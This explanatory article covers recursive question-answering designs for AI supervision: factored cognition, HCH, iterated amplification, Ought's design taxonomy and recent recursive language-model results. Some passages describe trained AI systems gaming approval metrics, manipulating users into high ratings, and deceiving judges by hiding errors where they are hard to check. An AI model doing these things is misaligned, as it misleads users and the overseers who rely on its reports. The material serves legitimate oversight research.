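# Recursive question-answering systems for amplifying human judgement: design and prototypes

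## What a recursive question-answering system is and what it is for

A recursive question-answering system organises work on a hard question by letting whoever receives it, a person or a computer model, ask smaller questions that bear on it. Other people or models answer those, and may ask smaller questions of their own. Each passes its answer back to whoever asked, until the first recipient can answer the original question. AI safety researchers took up the idea around 2016 because they wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work no single person could check in full.

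Most of the theory comes from Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI when he published the main paper on it in 2018. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, built software for such systems and ran experiments to test them with real people. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Christiano as a member of Ought's board, and Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) lists him as a donor.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

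A person with a computer and 15 minutes to answer a question can look up facts, do some sums and weigh a few considerations, but she probably can't learn a new branch of physics. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which introduces the group's project of that name, gives the example of a question about field theories in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Someone who has never heard of the subject will run out of time long before she has a good answer.

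Now suppose she has 100 assistants. Each is a copy of her, equally able and motivated, and also has 15 minutes of thinking time. But the copies run so fast that she sees an answer as soon as she hands over a task. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. More generally, amplification means making a weak question-answerer stronger by letting it call on copies of itself or other helpers.

If every assistant then gets 100 assistants on the same terms, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of thinking time in total. That is more than a working year, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. One more layer would bring the group to more than a million members.

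The total hours worked are a poor guide to what the group can do, because each assistant works for 15 minutes and starts out knowing only what is in the question. A physicist who studies for a year, by contrast, remembers what she learned months earlier. Ought asks what the group could achieve, and which tasks it could not do however many layers it had.

### The same idea at work on a multiplication

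A simple multiplication problem shows the mechanism better than the thought experiment does. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* (Ought, March 2018), published as technical background to the project, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?"

The human worker is called H. The theory treats H as a function that takes what is on her screen as input and returns one action, which she has only a short time to choose. Her screen shows her workspace, which holds a question, any notes or subquestions so far, and a place for the answer. She can write a note, ask a subquestion or reply. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together yield an answer to it. Here, H splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1.

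| Stage | Subquestions and answers in H's workspace | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Empty |
| After two subquestions | 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700; 50 × 5019 = 250,950 | Empty |
| After a third | The same, plus 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |

A separate instance of H answers each subquestion, in a workspace with the same structure. The worker who receives 300 × 5019 doesn't know that it is part of 351 × 5019. She may reply at once, or she may ask another worker for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros. The last piece, 1 × 5019, needs no helper, so the H answering the original question writes 5,019 directly into the addition. When the sum comes back, she copies it, 1,761,669, into her reply.

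The workspaces form a question tree, with the original question as the root and the subquestions as branches. Larger problems need more machinery, such as pointers, which let a worker pass on a whole book without reading it, and budgets, which limit how much work each workspace may delegate. The principle stays the same, and it applies to language models with little change. Ought's *Amplification*, a page in a programming tutorial, builds the system in four steps. It first adds a routine that proposes subquestions, then adds another that answers them, then feeds those answers to the original answerer as advice, and finally lets the answerers of subquestions ask subquestions too.

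The short time limit and the isolation make tasks such as multiplication harder for the worker. Ought explained the reason for them in a talk in May 2018. Each worker sees only one workspace and leaves soon afterwards, so nobody can build up an understanding that goes unrecorded. Apart from what the worker knew before she sat down, everything that influenced an action was on the screen when she took it. The record of the work is therefore nearly complete, and a machine-learning system can train on it.

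Factored cognition means solving a hard problem through many small contributions from people or models who each see little of the whole. Ought (2018) described the pieces as "mostly context-free". Ought first used the term for the mechanism, but in notes added to the transcript of the talk, the speaker said it should refer to the research question of whether and how people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. He added that a positive answer wouldn't amount to a method for making AI safe, because somebody would still have to show how to train a trustworthy system with it. A positive answer would also be useful outside AI safety, for instance in tools for delegating research, and Ought later described its own research assistant, Elicit, as an implementation of factored cognition.

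### Why supervision needs it

Developers training a machine-learning system need a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. For a game of Go, a program can compute who won. For driving a car, no program can compute how good the driving is, but a person can provide the signal by demonstrating good driving or judging it. For tasks such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person can neither do the work alone nor take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt.

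A system would learn very slowly if developers waited years for results before giving it feedback. For example, people may be able to say whether an economic policy was good once they have some years of growth figures.

Developers often pick a measurable stand-in for the goal they care about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society quite well as long as nobody is trying to raise it. A system trained hard to maximise it could do so by keeping up fraudulent appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings. The same problem arises when a person checks a system's work. Someone who can't tell a good economic plan from a bad one will approve the plan that looks good, and a system trained on her approval will learn to produce plans that look good.

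Question trees, if they work, offer a way round this. Each person judges only a piece of the plan, small enough to judge well, and the tree combines these judgements into a verdict that none of the contributors could have reached alone.

### HCH, and a loop that approaches it

How good could a tree get if cost were no object? Ought's taxonomy writes *f*(*x*, *n*) for a procedure that solves a task *x* with at most *n* calls to the human worker. Without any helpers,

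*f*(*x*, *n*) = H(*x*),

and the procedure solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. With recursion,

*f*(*x*, *n*) = H(*x*, H<sub>limit *n*</sub>),

which means that H works on *x* and may call further instances of H, who may do the same, up to *n* calls in total. Remove the limit on *n* and the result is HCH. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does. HCH is an idealisation and nobody can build it. Its use is to give a fairly exact meaning to a vague phrase, "what this person would conclude with all the help she could want".

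Even if every worker asks just two subquestions, a tree with twenty layers below the root has more than two million workspaces, which is too many to be practical. Christiano's solution is a training loop called iterated amplification. A person, H, receives a question, asks a model, X, some subquestions, and uses the answers to write a reply. X then trains on pairs of questions and replies, so that it learns to give in one step the reply that H reached with its help. This second half of the loop, called distillation, trains a fast model to imitate the answers of a slow, amplified system. The improved X then helps H in the next round.

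At first X answers at random. H can answer the easiest questions without help, and X learns to copy her answers. H can then give X the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X trains on her answers to those. In the multiplication example, once X can multiply by round numbers, H can use it to multiply by 351, and once X has learned to multiply by 351 directly, H can build on that. The team of H and X should always stay a little ahead of X alone, because otherwise X has nothing more to learn from it.

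With two subquestions each time, a round needs only one person and two calls to the model, however many rounds came before. If the imitation is faithful, each call replaces the entire tree of the previous round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that with unlimited data, model capacity and training time, X would converge to HCH, where it answers exactly as a person with access to X would. Real training stops short of this, and the theory doesn't establish how far short.

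The finished model, X, isn't a tree. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the decomposition serves only to generate training data, and X may arrive at its answers by quite different means. They count this as an advantage, since taking a problem whole is often much more efficient than solving its parts separately. But it also weakens the case for safety. In its 2018 talk, Ought commended the approach because any bad outcome would have to come through a sequence of steps that people endorsed. This is true of the model only so far as it faithfully copies the tree, and the notes added to the talk accept that somebody must verify this separately, perhaps by examining the inside of the network.

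### Producing answers and judging them

So far the tree has produced answers, which Ought calls factored generation. In Ought's example, a worker receives the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and must return a list. Factored evaluation instead uses decomposition to judge answers that someone else produced. The worker then only has to choose whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to the question about nouns.

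In an evaluation experiment, a judge with little context chooses from answers given by experts, who know more than she does. An expert may be honest or deceptive.

The multiplication shows why judging might be the easier job. Suppose one expert says 1,761,669 and a dishonest one says 1,751,669. The judge asks both for the parts. They agree on 300 × 5019, but the dishonest expert's parts must add up to 10,000 too little, so he claims that 50 × 5019 is 240,950. A second judge now has to decide between 250,950 and 240,950, which she can do by working out 5 × 5019 in her head. The judges have settled a dispute about a long multiplication by checking a short one, without checking the parts on which the experts agreed.

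Ought moved its experiments from generating answers to evaluating them in March 2019, and some of its reasons bear directly on supervision. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check a finished Sudoku, even if they could never have solved it. And when an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, people only need to be able to tell when those answers are good, so it makes little sense to rebuild the ability to produce them from 15-minute pieces of work.

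Trees that evaluate answers also have a more technical use, which is training a learner that can't match a good answer exactly. A tree that generates answers gives this learner an example to imitate, but no guidance on which of two imperfect attempts is better. A tree that evaluates answers can rank the attempts, and a developer can use the ranking as a reward. Ought expected systems in real use to combine both kinds of tree.

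### What would have to be true

People may not be able to split hard questions into smaller ones. Multiplication comes with a rule for splitting it, but most questions worth asking don't. Ought's talk gave a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook as an especially hard case. A reader would ordinarily solve it using concepts built up over many earlier exercises. Newcomers with 15 minutes each would have to write those concepts down for one another, and the speaker said it wasn't entirely clear to him how they could. Hubinger raises a related worry about flashes of insight. If some problems can be solved only through such flashes, and trees of people can't reproduce them, then HCH fails on those problems, and so does any model trained to approximate it.

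One worker's error can spread up the tree. Suppose the worker with 50 × 5019 drops a zero and returns 25,095. If H passes this on, the root answer becomes 1,535,814. She might notice that this is too low, because 350 × 5,000 is 1,750,000, but few questions have such an easy check. According to Ought's taxonomy, a mistake at the root spoils the final answer, and a mistake further down can spoil it too unless the workers above take care. Larger trees are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each worker errs one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a tree of 100 workers is free of error only about 37% of the time.

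Another question is whether the result holds when a contributor is trying to deceive the judge. A deceiver places errors where the judge is least likely to look or least able to understand what she finds, whereas an honest worker's mistakes can fall anywhere and are often obvious. This case matters most for supervising AI, because a system trained to win approval may learn to deceive in this way. Ought set itself the demanding standard that the judge must consistently find the honest answer, even against a deceptive expert who is highly skilled or whom the rules favour.

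## Design choices: how work, data and attention are divided

Short-lived workers can answer a hard question by passing subquestions to one another, but systems built this way can differ greatly. Their designers must decide how many workers a question may use, what each worker sees, how workers pass on material too long to read, and whether anyone may later change an answer. These choices affect how easily people can split a question and how far one person's mistake spreads.

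Ought's taxonomy, which supplied the multiplication example, works through these design choices one at a time. It mostly reviews Christiano's ideas, and it starts with mechanisms that Ought considered clearly too weak on their own, because the later ones build on them. Ought wanted to guarantee, roughly, that for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work would reach that quality. HCH assumes unlimited helpers, so it leaves open what happens when a system can make only *n* calls to a human worker.

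### One worker, a line of workers, a tree

The simplest system, *f*(*x*, *n*) = H(*x*), is H working alone. It uses one call regardless of *n*, so no errors can arise between workers.

Iteration puts workers in a line. Each receives the original task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls,

*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The worker in the innermost call goes first. She starts from an empty draft, "init", and sees that two more people will follow her. The last worker sees a count of zero and knows her answer is final. A long line of workers can sketch, revise and start again, which already makes it much more powerful than one person.

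Everything the workers in the line have learned must fit into notes that the next worker can read with time left to add to them. At 250 words a minute, reading 3,750 words would take a worker's full 15 minutes. Any fact that a worker leaves out of the notes is lost to everyone after her. The line is also slow, because each worker must wait for the previous one to finish. A hundred workers at 15 minutes each take 25 hours.

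Recursion, *f*(*x*, *n*) = H(*x*, H<sub>limit *n*</sub>), arranges workers in a tree instead of a line, with a global limit of *n* calls shared among them. The root worker reads only her helpers' answers, not their work, and people with unrelated subquestions can work at the same time. But she must know what to ask before anyone has looked at the details, and no helper sees what the others have found.

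Recursion probably lets a language model solve more problems than iteration does. Like H, a language model can attend to only a limited amount at once, and its limit is the context window. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) compared models that do all their work in one context with models that can open a fresh context for a subtask and bring back only the answer. A single-context model can make room by summarising its earlier work, which is a form of iteration. Yang and colleagues proved that no single-context method does better than summarising, which can solve the problems whose working memory fits in the window. A recursive model with the same window, of size *S*, can solve any problem that takes up to 2<sup>O(*S*)</sup> steps. This second group of problems is larger only if exponential time can solve problems that polynomial memory can't. Most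 complexity theorists believe that it can, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem concerns attention, and recursion may save attention while using enormous amounts of labour. Yang and colleagues note that the chain of suspended contexts may have to be exponentially deep, and that a model may solve the same subtask repeatedly unless the system stores answers for reuse. They also trained models to solve logic puzzles and evaluate Go positions on a four-by-four board, and recursion improved accuracy on long problems in both tasks. But the training examples came from known search procedures, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could find a way to split a question when it isn't given one.

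A builder must also decide what the asker keeps and what the helper knows. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a recursive model's open contexts as a stack of frames, where the running model can read only the top frame. In the basic design by Yang and colleagues, the asker gets the answer back without the text of her question, so she has to remember why she wanted it. One variant keeps the question beside the answer, as H's workspace does. Another shows every helper the root question, which may help her give a relevant answer, but it also takes up part of her screen and removes some of the isolation that Ought wanted.

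Someone or something must decide when to stop splitting a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of systems that look up documents before they answer, describes one that splits a query only if it can't be answered from the model's own knowledge or the documents the system finds. The survey points out that iteration and recursion both need a rule for whether to run another round, and that this rule can wrongly prevent a round that was needed. A fixed sequence of steps can't fail in this way. In Ought's design, H makes the decision herself in each workspace.

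The global limit bounds the total work and also removes an ambiguity in the definition of HCH. In a discussion under Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a commenter observed that the definition may have many solutions, some of them strange. Suppose that H answers every question by asking a helper the same question and passing on the reply. Then "yes" and "no" both satisfy the definition. With at most *n* calls, somebody at the bottom has to answer without help, and her answer determines the rest of the tree.

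### What happens to the clock while H waits

In the thought experiment with 100 assistants, answers arrive instantly, but real helpers take time. If H's 15 minutes keep running while they work, the entire tree below her has to finish within that time, and the subquestions help her very little. Ought considered three ways to avoid this problem.

The first option is to stop the clock whenever H is waiting, but she keeps thinking while it is stopped. If she asks six subquestions in turn and each takes 20 minutes, she has two extra hours to think about the problem, so the short time limit no longer limits her thinking.

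Alternatively, the system can pause the work while a subquestion is being answered, then give it to a different person. One person works until they ask the first subquestion, a second takes over when the answer arrives, and a third continues after the next answer. In the multiplication example, the person who asks for 300 × 5019 never sees the answer, 1,505,700. The second person opens the workspace, finds the question with its answer, and has to work out that 50 × 5019 should come next. They can see the first person's reasoning only if that person wrote it down.

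The third possibility is that H writes a small program in advance to combine the answers, such as "add the three results", and leaves before they arrive. This works for multiplication, because the method of combining the parts doesn't depend on their values. It fails when the second question depends on the first answer. For example, a worker who asks whether a patient has a fever can't decide what to ask next until she has the answer.

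Ought preferred replacing the worker, and thought losing her unwritten thoughts was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. Stopping the clock gives up the constraint that the project was meant to study, and combining answers by program rules out too many kinds of reasoning. Replacement also fits the treatment of H as a function from what is on the screen to one action, because if everything that matters is on the screen, it makes no difference who takes the next action. In practice, people will write worse notes than they should, and some successors will repeat work or abandon a plan they don't understand.

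Language models largely avoid the problem. In the design by Yang and colleagues, the system sets the asker's context aside while the helper works and restores it when the answer arrives, so the asker can't do any reasoning in the meantime.

### Rationing time or rationing text

A workspace can take many forms, such as a list of H's actions and their results, plain text, a document, a nested outline, or a full computer desktop. Ought wanted the visible part of any workspace to have a fixed, finite size, so that the policy H carries out is finite as well. Even so, a screen of 200 characters drawn from 50 symbols has 50<sup>200</sup> possible states, a number with 340 digits.

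A builder can limit the minutes a worker spends, the characters she reads and writes, or both. The limit is meant to stop workers from building up an understanding that they don't write down, and a time limit addresses this directly. But a fast reader gets far more done in 15 minutes than a slow one, and a nervous worker may skip the notes to save time. A time limit also means little for a model, whose speed depends on the hardware.

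A character limit is the same for everyone, and a program can enforce it. It also makes the record easier to learn from, because each step is short. But a person can think for an hour before typing ten words, and none of that thinking is recorded. A tight limit also encourages abbreviations and half-sentences that the next worker misreads.

Limits on text and time have more similar effects when a language model reasons by writing. Yang and colleagues count the model's intermediate reasoning towards the size of its context, so a limit on text also limits that reasoning. With people, a builder who wants to control unrecorded thought needs a time limit.

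### Sharing out a budget

Each worker sees only her own workspace, so the system needs a way to apply a global limit of *n* calls locally. Ought does this by attaching a budget to each workspace, as Christiano had already done in his own code. When H asks a subquestion, she sets the maximum amount of her budget that it may use. The reply includes the amount the helper actually used, and the system deducts only that amount.

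Suppose H has 20 calls to work out 351 × 5019 and allows up to eight for the subquestion 300 × 5019. The helper asks another worker for 3 × 5019, adds two zeros and replies. Together they have used two calls, so H has 18 left. If unused calls were not returned, H would have 12. Every subquestion uses at least one call from the asker's allowance, so the tree of subquestions can't grow forever.

H must judge how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it. If H sets the budget too low, the helper has to reply with whatever she has, and H may mistake a guess for a finished answer unless the helper says that she ran out of budget. If H sets it too high, the first helper can use up the money meant for the others. Estimating the difficulty of a subquestion is itself hard, and H can only delegate it by spending more of the budget.

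### Pointers: handling what nobody has time to read

In the design described so far, every worker has to read everything she passes on. This rules out even routine tasks when the input is large, such as sorting a list of a million items, because a worker with 15 minutes can't read the whole list.

Ought solves this with pointers, labels that stand for data. If H writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the square brackets turn both numbers into separate pieces of data, and her helper sees:

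What is #1 * #2?

The helper can pass the labels along without looking at the values they stand for, for instance by asking "Is #1 equal to 1?" If she needs a value, she can open the pointer. Viewing #2 shows her 5019.

The same device lets H work with a whole book. H receives the task "Summarize the book #1". When she opens #1, she sees the novel's first sentence and a second pointer, #2, which stands for everything after it. Opening #2 shows the next sentence and #3, and so on. Programmers call this structure a linked list, in which each entry holds one item and a pointer to the rest. H can read and summarise a few sentences, then ask someone else to summarise the rest of the book, which she includes in her request by typing "#4".

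The way the data are arranged has a large effect on how much of the work can happen at the same time. If each worker reads one sentence and passes on the rest, a book of 5,000 sentences needs a chain of 5,000 workers, and the first has to wait for all the others. If the book is instead split in half repeatedly, every sentence is at most 13 levels below the top. The resulting tree still has thousands of workers, but most of them can work at the same time.

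Ought's data never change once created. A worker who wants a different list makes a new one, which may share parts with the old. This lets her follow a simple instruction to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. If she could alter a document in use elsewhere in the tree, she would also have to consider people whose questions she had never seen.

The obvious danger of pointers is that a worker may not open one she should have. For example, someone who asks for a summary "from #4 onwards" has assumed that #4 is the next part of the novel and not an index. Pointers also help only if somebody can find the right place to look. Yang and colleagues argue that when a fact is hidden in a long text, recursion is useful once the relevant passage is in view, or if the model has another way to retrieve it.

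Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system with the same combination of labels and helpers. It stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access its parts. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls further models on them. By putting these calls in a loop, the model can delegate thousands of subtasks without writing each one out. The system also stores intermediate results in variables and shows the model only a shortened version of anything its code prints.

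The researchers compared this with an agent that reads documents in sequence and summarises whenever its context fills up. They also varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0 the model has the stored text and no helpers, at depth 1 it may call ordinary models as helpers, and at greater depths its helpers may call helpers of their own. The root model in these runs was GPT-5.

| Method | Questions about code | Research over 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing pairs |
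|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text, no helpers (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Summarising fails almost completely on the pairs task, where the answer depends on nearly every combination of entries, so a summary can't safely leave any out. On the research questions, most of the improvement comes from the stored text alone, and helpers add only a few points. Helpers matter more when the model has to interpret almost every line, as in the labelling task. With a different root model, Qwen3-Coder, adding helpers lowered accuracy on the code questions from 66% to 56%.

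The comparison isn't quite fair to summarising, because Zhang and colleagues saved money by having the small GPT-5-nano write the summaries, while the recursive system used the larger GPT-5-mini for its helpers. The pairs test has only 20 questions and the labelling test 50, so small differences on them mean little. A cap on depth, unlike a budget, doesn't limit the number of helpers at each level. At depth 2, the labelling task cost $1.10 a question on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive.

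### What the system could compute in principle

Ought claimed that a system with pointers and either recursion or iteration is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

One argument uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a long tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, it follows a fixed table of rules that uses only the current symbol and the machine's internal state to determine what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on the tape.

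A person can easily perform one step. H sees the state, the current symbol and two pointers, one to the tape on the left and one to the tape on the right. She looks up the rule, writes the new symbol and hands the new situation to the next worker. She never sees more than one or two cells of the tape, which may be millions of cells long. In Ought's other approach, workers carry out the rules of an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language that handles data much as the system does. Once workers can run the interpreter, they can run any program written for it.

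Pointers greatly expand the range of problems that HCH can solve in theory. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger showed that a version whose workers exchange only plain text can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input's length. With pointers, HCH can solve every problem that some program can decide. His proofs assume a person who reliably solves any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a perfectly trained model.

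In the proof for plain text, workers have no pointers, and the tape may be far too long to write into a question. A worker therefore asks about one cell at one step. To say what the machine is doing at step 1,000, she needs its state at step 999, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side. She asks helpers for these, and they ask about step 998, and so on back to step 0, where the answers are known. The questions stay short because even a very large step number takes little room to write down.

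A 50-step computation needs more than 2<sup>50</sup> of these questions, over a quadrillion, unless the system stores earlier answers and reuses them. With a tape made of pointers, 50 workers in a line could do the same computation.

Universality therefore guarantees little in practice. It doesn't limit the resources a task requires, and a method that needs a quadrillion people is unusable. It also holds only if every worker follows the rules exactly. Real people make mistakes, and one wrong symbol on the tape can change everything after it.

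Most importantly, the argument assumes that the workers are given a program and only have to run it. A cheap computer would copy symbols according to a table better than people do. The interesting case is a question about transit policy or a novel's plot, where nobody has a program and the workers have to find a way through. If they fail, it will be because they couldn't work out, in 15-minute pieces, what the computation should be, not because of the notation for pointers.

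### Going back to an earlier worker

In the basic design, a worker gives one answer and her workspace closes. This wastes what she has learned when the next question is closely related. For example, someone who has just found the area of an American football field is well prepared to find the area of a soccer pitch.

Ought allows follow-up messages by giving workers labels. H creates a helper, @1, who hasn't seen any messages. She asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets back an answer and a new label, @2, which refers to the helper after that exchange. H can then ask @2, "What about a soccer field?", and @2 will understand because her history includes the earlier question. This reply comes with another label, @3. All three labels remain available, so H can return to @2 and ask about a tennis court, and that helper won't have seen the soccer question. H can also ask one helper to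 have two others debate a question and return a list of their arguments.

Unlike a program, a person can't save their state and resume from it repeatedly. Ought's solution to the waiting problem also works here. The system treats the state of the workspace as the state of the worker, so a different person can handle each message. The workspace, which may now hold several questions and replies, becomes a running log of what its workers saw and did, and "@2" means whoever reads that log up to that point. Anything an earlier worker knew but didn't write down is lost. The log also grows with each exchange, and a newcomer who has to read all of it before answering a short question might have answered a fresh question faster.

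### Changing what is on the page

Up to this point, workers could only add to a workspace. An append-only record is complete, so anyone can see how the work reached its present state. But when the amount of visible text is fixed, old dead ends take up space that the current work needs.

Ought's alternative lets workers edit their workspace. In its example, H must estimate how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. Her workspace has two slots. Slot A holds the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and slot B holds a pointer to five ways of approaching the task. She asks for all five approaches to be tried and directs the result to slot A, where it replaces the dime's volume when it arrives.

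A person who had worked on the problem from the start would still remember that number. Her successor sees only the current version of the page, so she may use another call to find it again or, worse, not realise that anyone ever looked for it. Edits therefore make a series of workers a poorer substitute for one continuous thinker. Ought responded by no longer treating the workers as one thinker. Each might have 15 minutes to make a single change to a page she had never seen.

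A worker who makes one small improvement to a page has an easier job than the root worker in a recursive scheme, because she has less to get wrong. The root worker can reduce her responsibility for the answer by doing very little herself and delegating the rest, but she can make mistakes in doing that too. But once anyone submits a reply, the workspace closes and its errors become permanent.

Persistence removes that last restriction by keeping workspaces open after they have produced a reply. A question such as "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts with the answer "I don't know", and people improve it for as long as the budget lasts. Each person receives a workspace and makes one small change, or passes if she sees nothing to improve. If she changes the reply, the system updates the workspace the question came from and marks it "stale", meaning somebody should look at it again. If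 she rewords a subquestion, the system marks that subquestion's workspace as stale.

An error in Ought's football example shows how this could help. The example gives the area of the field as 4,351 square metres, but a full field, including end zones, covers about 5,351. In an append-only system, the wrong figure would have gone up the tree and stayed there. In a persistent one, a later worker might see in the notes that the field is 109.1 metres long and realise that an area of 4,351 square metres would make it only 40 metres wide, when a real field is almost 49. She could then correct the reply, and the system would mark any work that used it as stale.

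The system must now choose which workspace someone should work on next. Workers can't make this choice because each sees only one workspace. Ought thought that going through all the workspaces in turn might be enough in theory, but recognised that the choice could greatly affect efficiency. Its later group experiments had to find a practical schedule. Budgets also need rethinking. Ought's best guess was to give each subquestion a small budget at first and add to it later, marking the workspace as stale after each increase so that someone would return and use the added budget.

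A correction five levels down may require five people, one after another, to reopen workspaces that they or others had considered finished. If one of them rewords a subquestion in response, the changes travel down again. The mechanism itself does not prevent two workers from undoing each other's edits indefinitely. It is also unclear whether repeated improvement makes answers more reliable as the number of calls grows. Ought suspected a link but left the question open.

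### Letting the group examine its own work

A tree can go wrong even when every worker responds sensibly to what is on her screen, because the mistake isn't contained in any single workspace. For example, two branches may rely on different definitions of the same word, or half the budget may go to a side issue.

Ought's remedy is reflection, in which a command turns the entire tree of workspaces into data and gives H a pointer to it. She can then ask helpers about the tree as she would about a book. For example, she can ask how much of the budget went on each kind of operation, or whether any worker set off a search through more than a million possibilities.

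If the pointer also covers the workspaces above her, H can use it to find out why someone is asking. A worker reporting an area may not know whether square feet or square metres would be more useful. She could send a question back up the tree, but with reflection she can ask a helper to look at the context and say which unit is more useful. This reduces isolation somewhat, because information from the root now reaches workers who would otherwise never see it.

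A tree with a million workspaces is hard to understand for people who have only 15 minutes each. If they could understand it well, they could repair whatever stops the system from solving hard problems, but they may only be able to do so once the system can already solve hard problems. Ought describes this as a possible bootstrapping issue and offers no solution. Narrow questions that a program could largely answer, such as how much each branch spent, seem a safer use of reflection than asking whether the reasoning was sound.

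Reflection looks at work that has already happened. Meta-execution lets a group deliberate over each step beforehand. In an ordinary tree, H looks at her workspace and chooses an action, and nobody knows quite how she chose it. Meta-execution replaces her with another tree, whose root question is:

What action should we take in context #1?

Here #1 stands for the workspace that H would have seen. Pointers hide its contents, down to individual letters if necessary. Opening #1 might show that it is a question starting with the word #2, and opening #2 might show that the word starts with the letter #4. The workers in this second tree discuss what the first tree should do next, and their conclusion becomes one action in that tree.

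Ought saw two advantages in this arrangement. It makes stored answers more useful, because an action that depends on only part of the context applies to every context that shares that part. It may also protect H from text that would cause her to malfunction, such as a message written to manipulate its reader. The message may lose its effect if no one reads all of it, and the group can analyse it piece by piece.

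But if a task takes 1,000 actions and the group needs 200 calls to settle each one, the task needs 200,000 calls. The workers also can't use many of the skills that made them worth employing. An English speaker can understand a sentence at a glance, but someone who receives its letters through pointers has to reconstruct the words and grammar step by step. The group may carefully agree on an action without any member having understood the question.

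### When the world changes during the work

All of this assumes that the root question contains everything the workers need, either directly or through pointers. Often it doesn't, and someone may have to look up a fact, hold a conversation or operate a computer.

Ought would let workers search reference sites such as Wikipedia, because these change little in the time it takes to solve a problem. Conversation with a user is harder to handle, because each message changes the situation. If fifty workers each wrote to the same user, she would receive fifty messages from people who hadn't read one another's.

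One way to prevent colliding messages to the user is a special pointer, &1, that nobody can copy. When H passes it to a helper, she loses it, so only one person can write to the user at a time. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the user's reply comes with a new one, &2. However, a worker who holds the pointer without using it keeps everyone else waiting.

Alternatively, the system can keep the user outside the tree. In Ought's version, the root question asks which message to send next and includes a pointer to a transcript of the conversation. The tree produces one message, the system sends it, and when the user replies, the whole computation runs again with the longer transcript. If each run used 10,000 workspaces, a 20-turn conversation would require 200,000. Persistent workspaces would reduce this number, because the system would treat each new line as an edit to the transcript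 and mark as stale only the work that had relied on the old version. After a small change, most of the tree might still be usable. Somebody must judge how small a change has to be for the old work to remain good enough, and if a dependence on the old transcript went unnoticed, an outdated answer would stay in use.

The taxonomy leaves out choices that affect how much work a tree takes more than what it can achieve in principle, such as caching and lazy evaluation, which delays a subquestion until someone needs its answer. One system can combine several of the remaining choices, and each has a characteristic failure.

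| Design choice | Gain | Cost | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot answer | One call and no coordination | Only 15 minutes of work | A shallow answer to a deep question |
| Iteration | Unlimited revision | Workers must take turns and reread notes | A fact dropped from the notes is lost |
| Recursion with a call limit | Separate people can work at once | H must choose subquestions early | Good answers to the wrong subquestions |
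| Replacing the waiting worker | The time limit keeps its meaning | Unwritten thoughts disappear | The successor misreads or repeats the plan |
| Time limit | Restricts unrecorded thinking | Fast and slow workers do unequal amounts | Hasty reading |
| Character limit | Same for everyone and easy to enforce | Doesn't limit how long people think | Cryptic notes |
| Budgets | A finite tree with shared resources | H must guess how hard a question is | A helper who ran out passes off a guess |
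| Pointers | Data of any size | Extra steps to open and arrange data | H leaves closed what she should have read |
| Follow-up messages | Reuse of earlier context | A growing record to reread | The new reader lacks what the old one knew |
| Edits | A page that stays short | Loss of history | Workers overwrite something still needed |
| Persistence with stale marks | Late corrections reach the root | Repeated rereading and a need for scheduling | Edits that never settle |
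| Reflection | Faults of the whole tree become visible | Large trees are hard to understand | False confidence after a partial check |
| Meta-execution | A group considers each action | The number of calls multiplies | Nobody grasps the question as a whole |
| Uncopyable pointer to the user | No conflicting messages | Only one worker at a time can write | An idle holder blocks the rest |
| Rerunning the tree on a transcript | Workers need no direct access to the user | Work repeats at every turn | Outdated answers survive as "reusable" |

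## Arguments about whether a tree of limited people can be trusted

Christiano and Ought thought that a question tree could deserve more trust than any single worker in it, even though every design can go wrong in its own way. Their first argument is that each worker has only a small task. In OpenAI's example, a worker asked to defend a computer network considers attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Much further down the tree, another worker decides whether one line in a log file is suspicious. If people can split the large task in this way and do the smallest pieces, as the method assumes, nobody has to take a step they can't judge.

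The steps also come from people who mean well. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself solving a problem together. He expects each copy to make an honest effort to help and to point out mistakes, and he calls this cooperative behaviour corrigible. He thinks particular optimisation pressures cause AI systems to go wrong. He plans to start with weak workers who are free of those pressures, combine them without introducing the pressures, and repeat.

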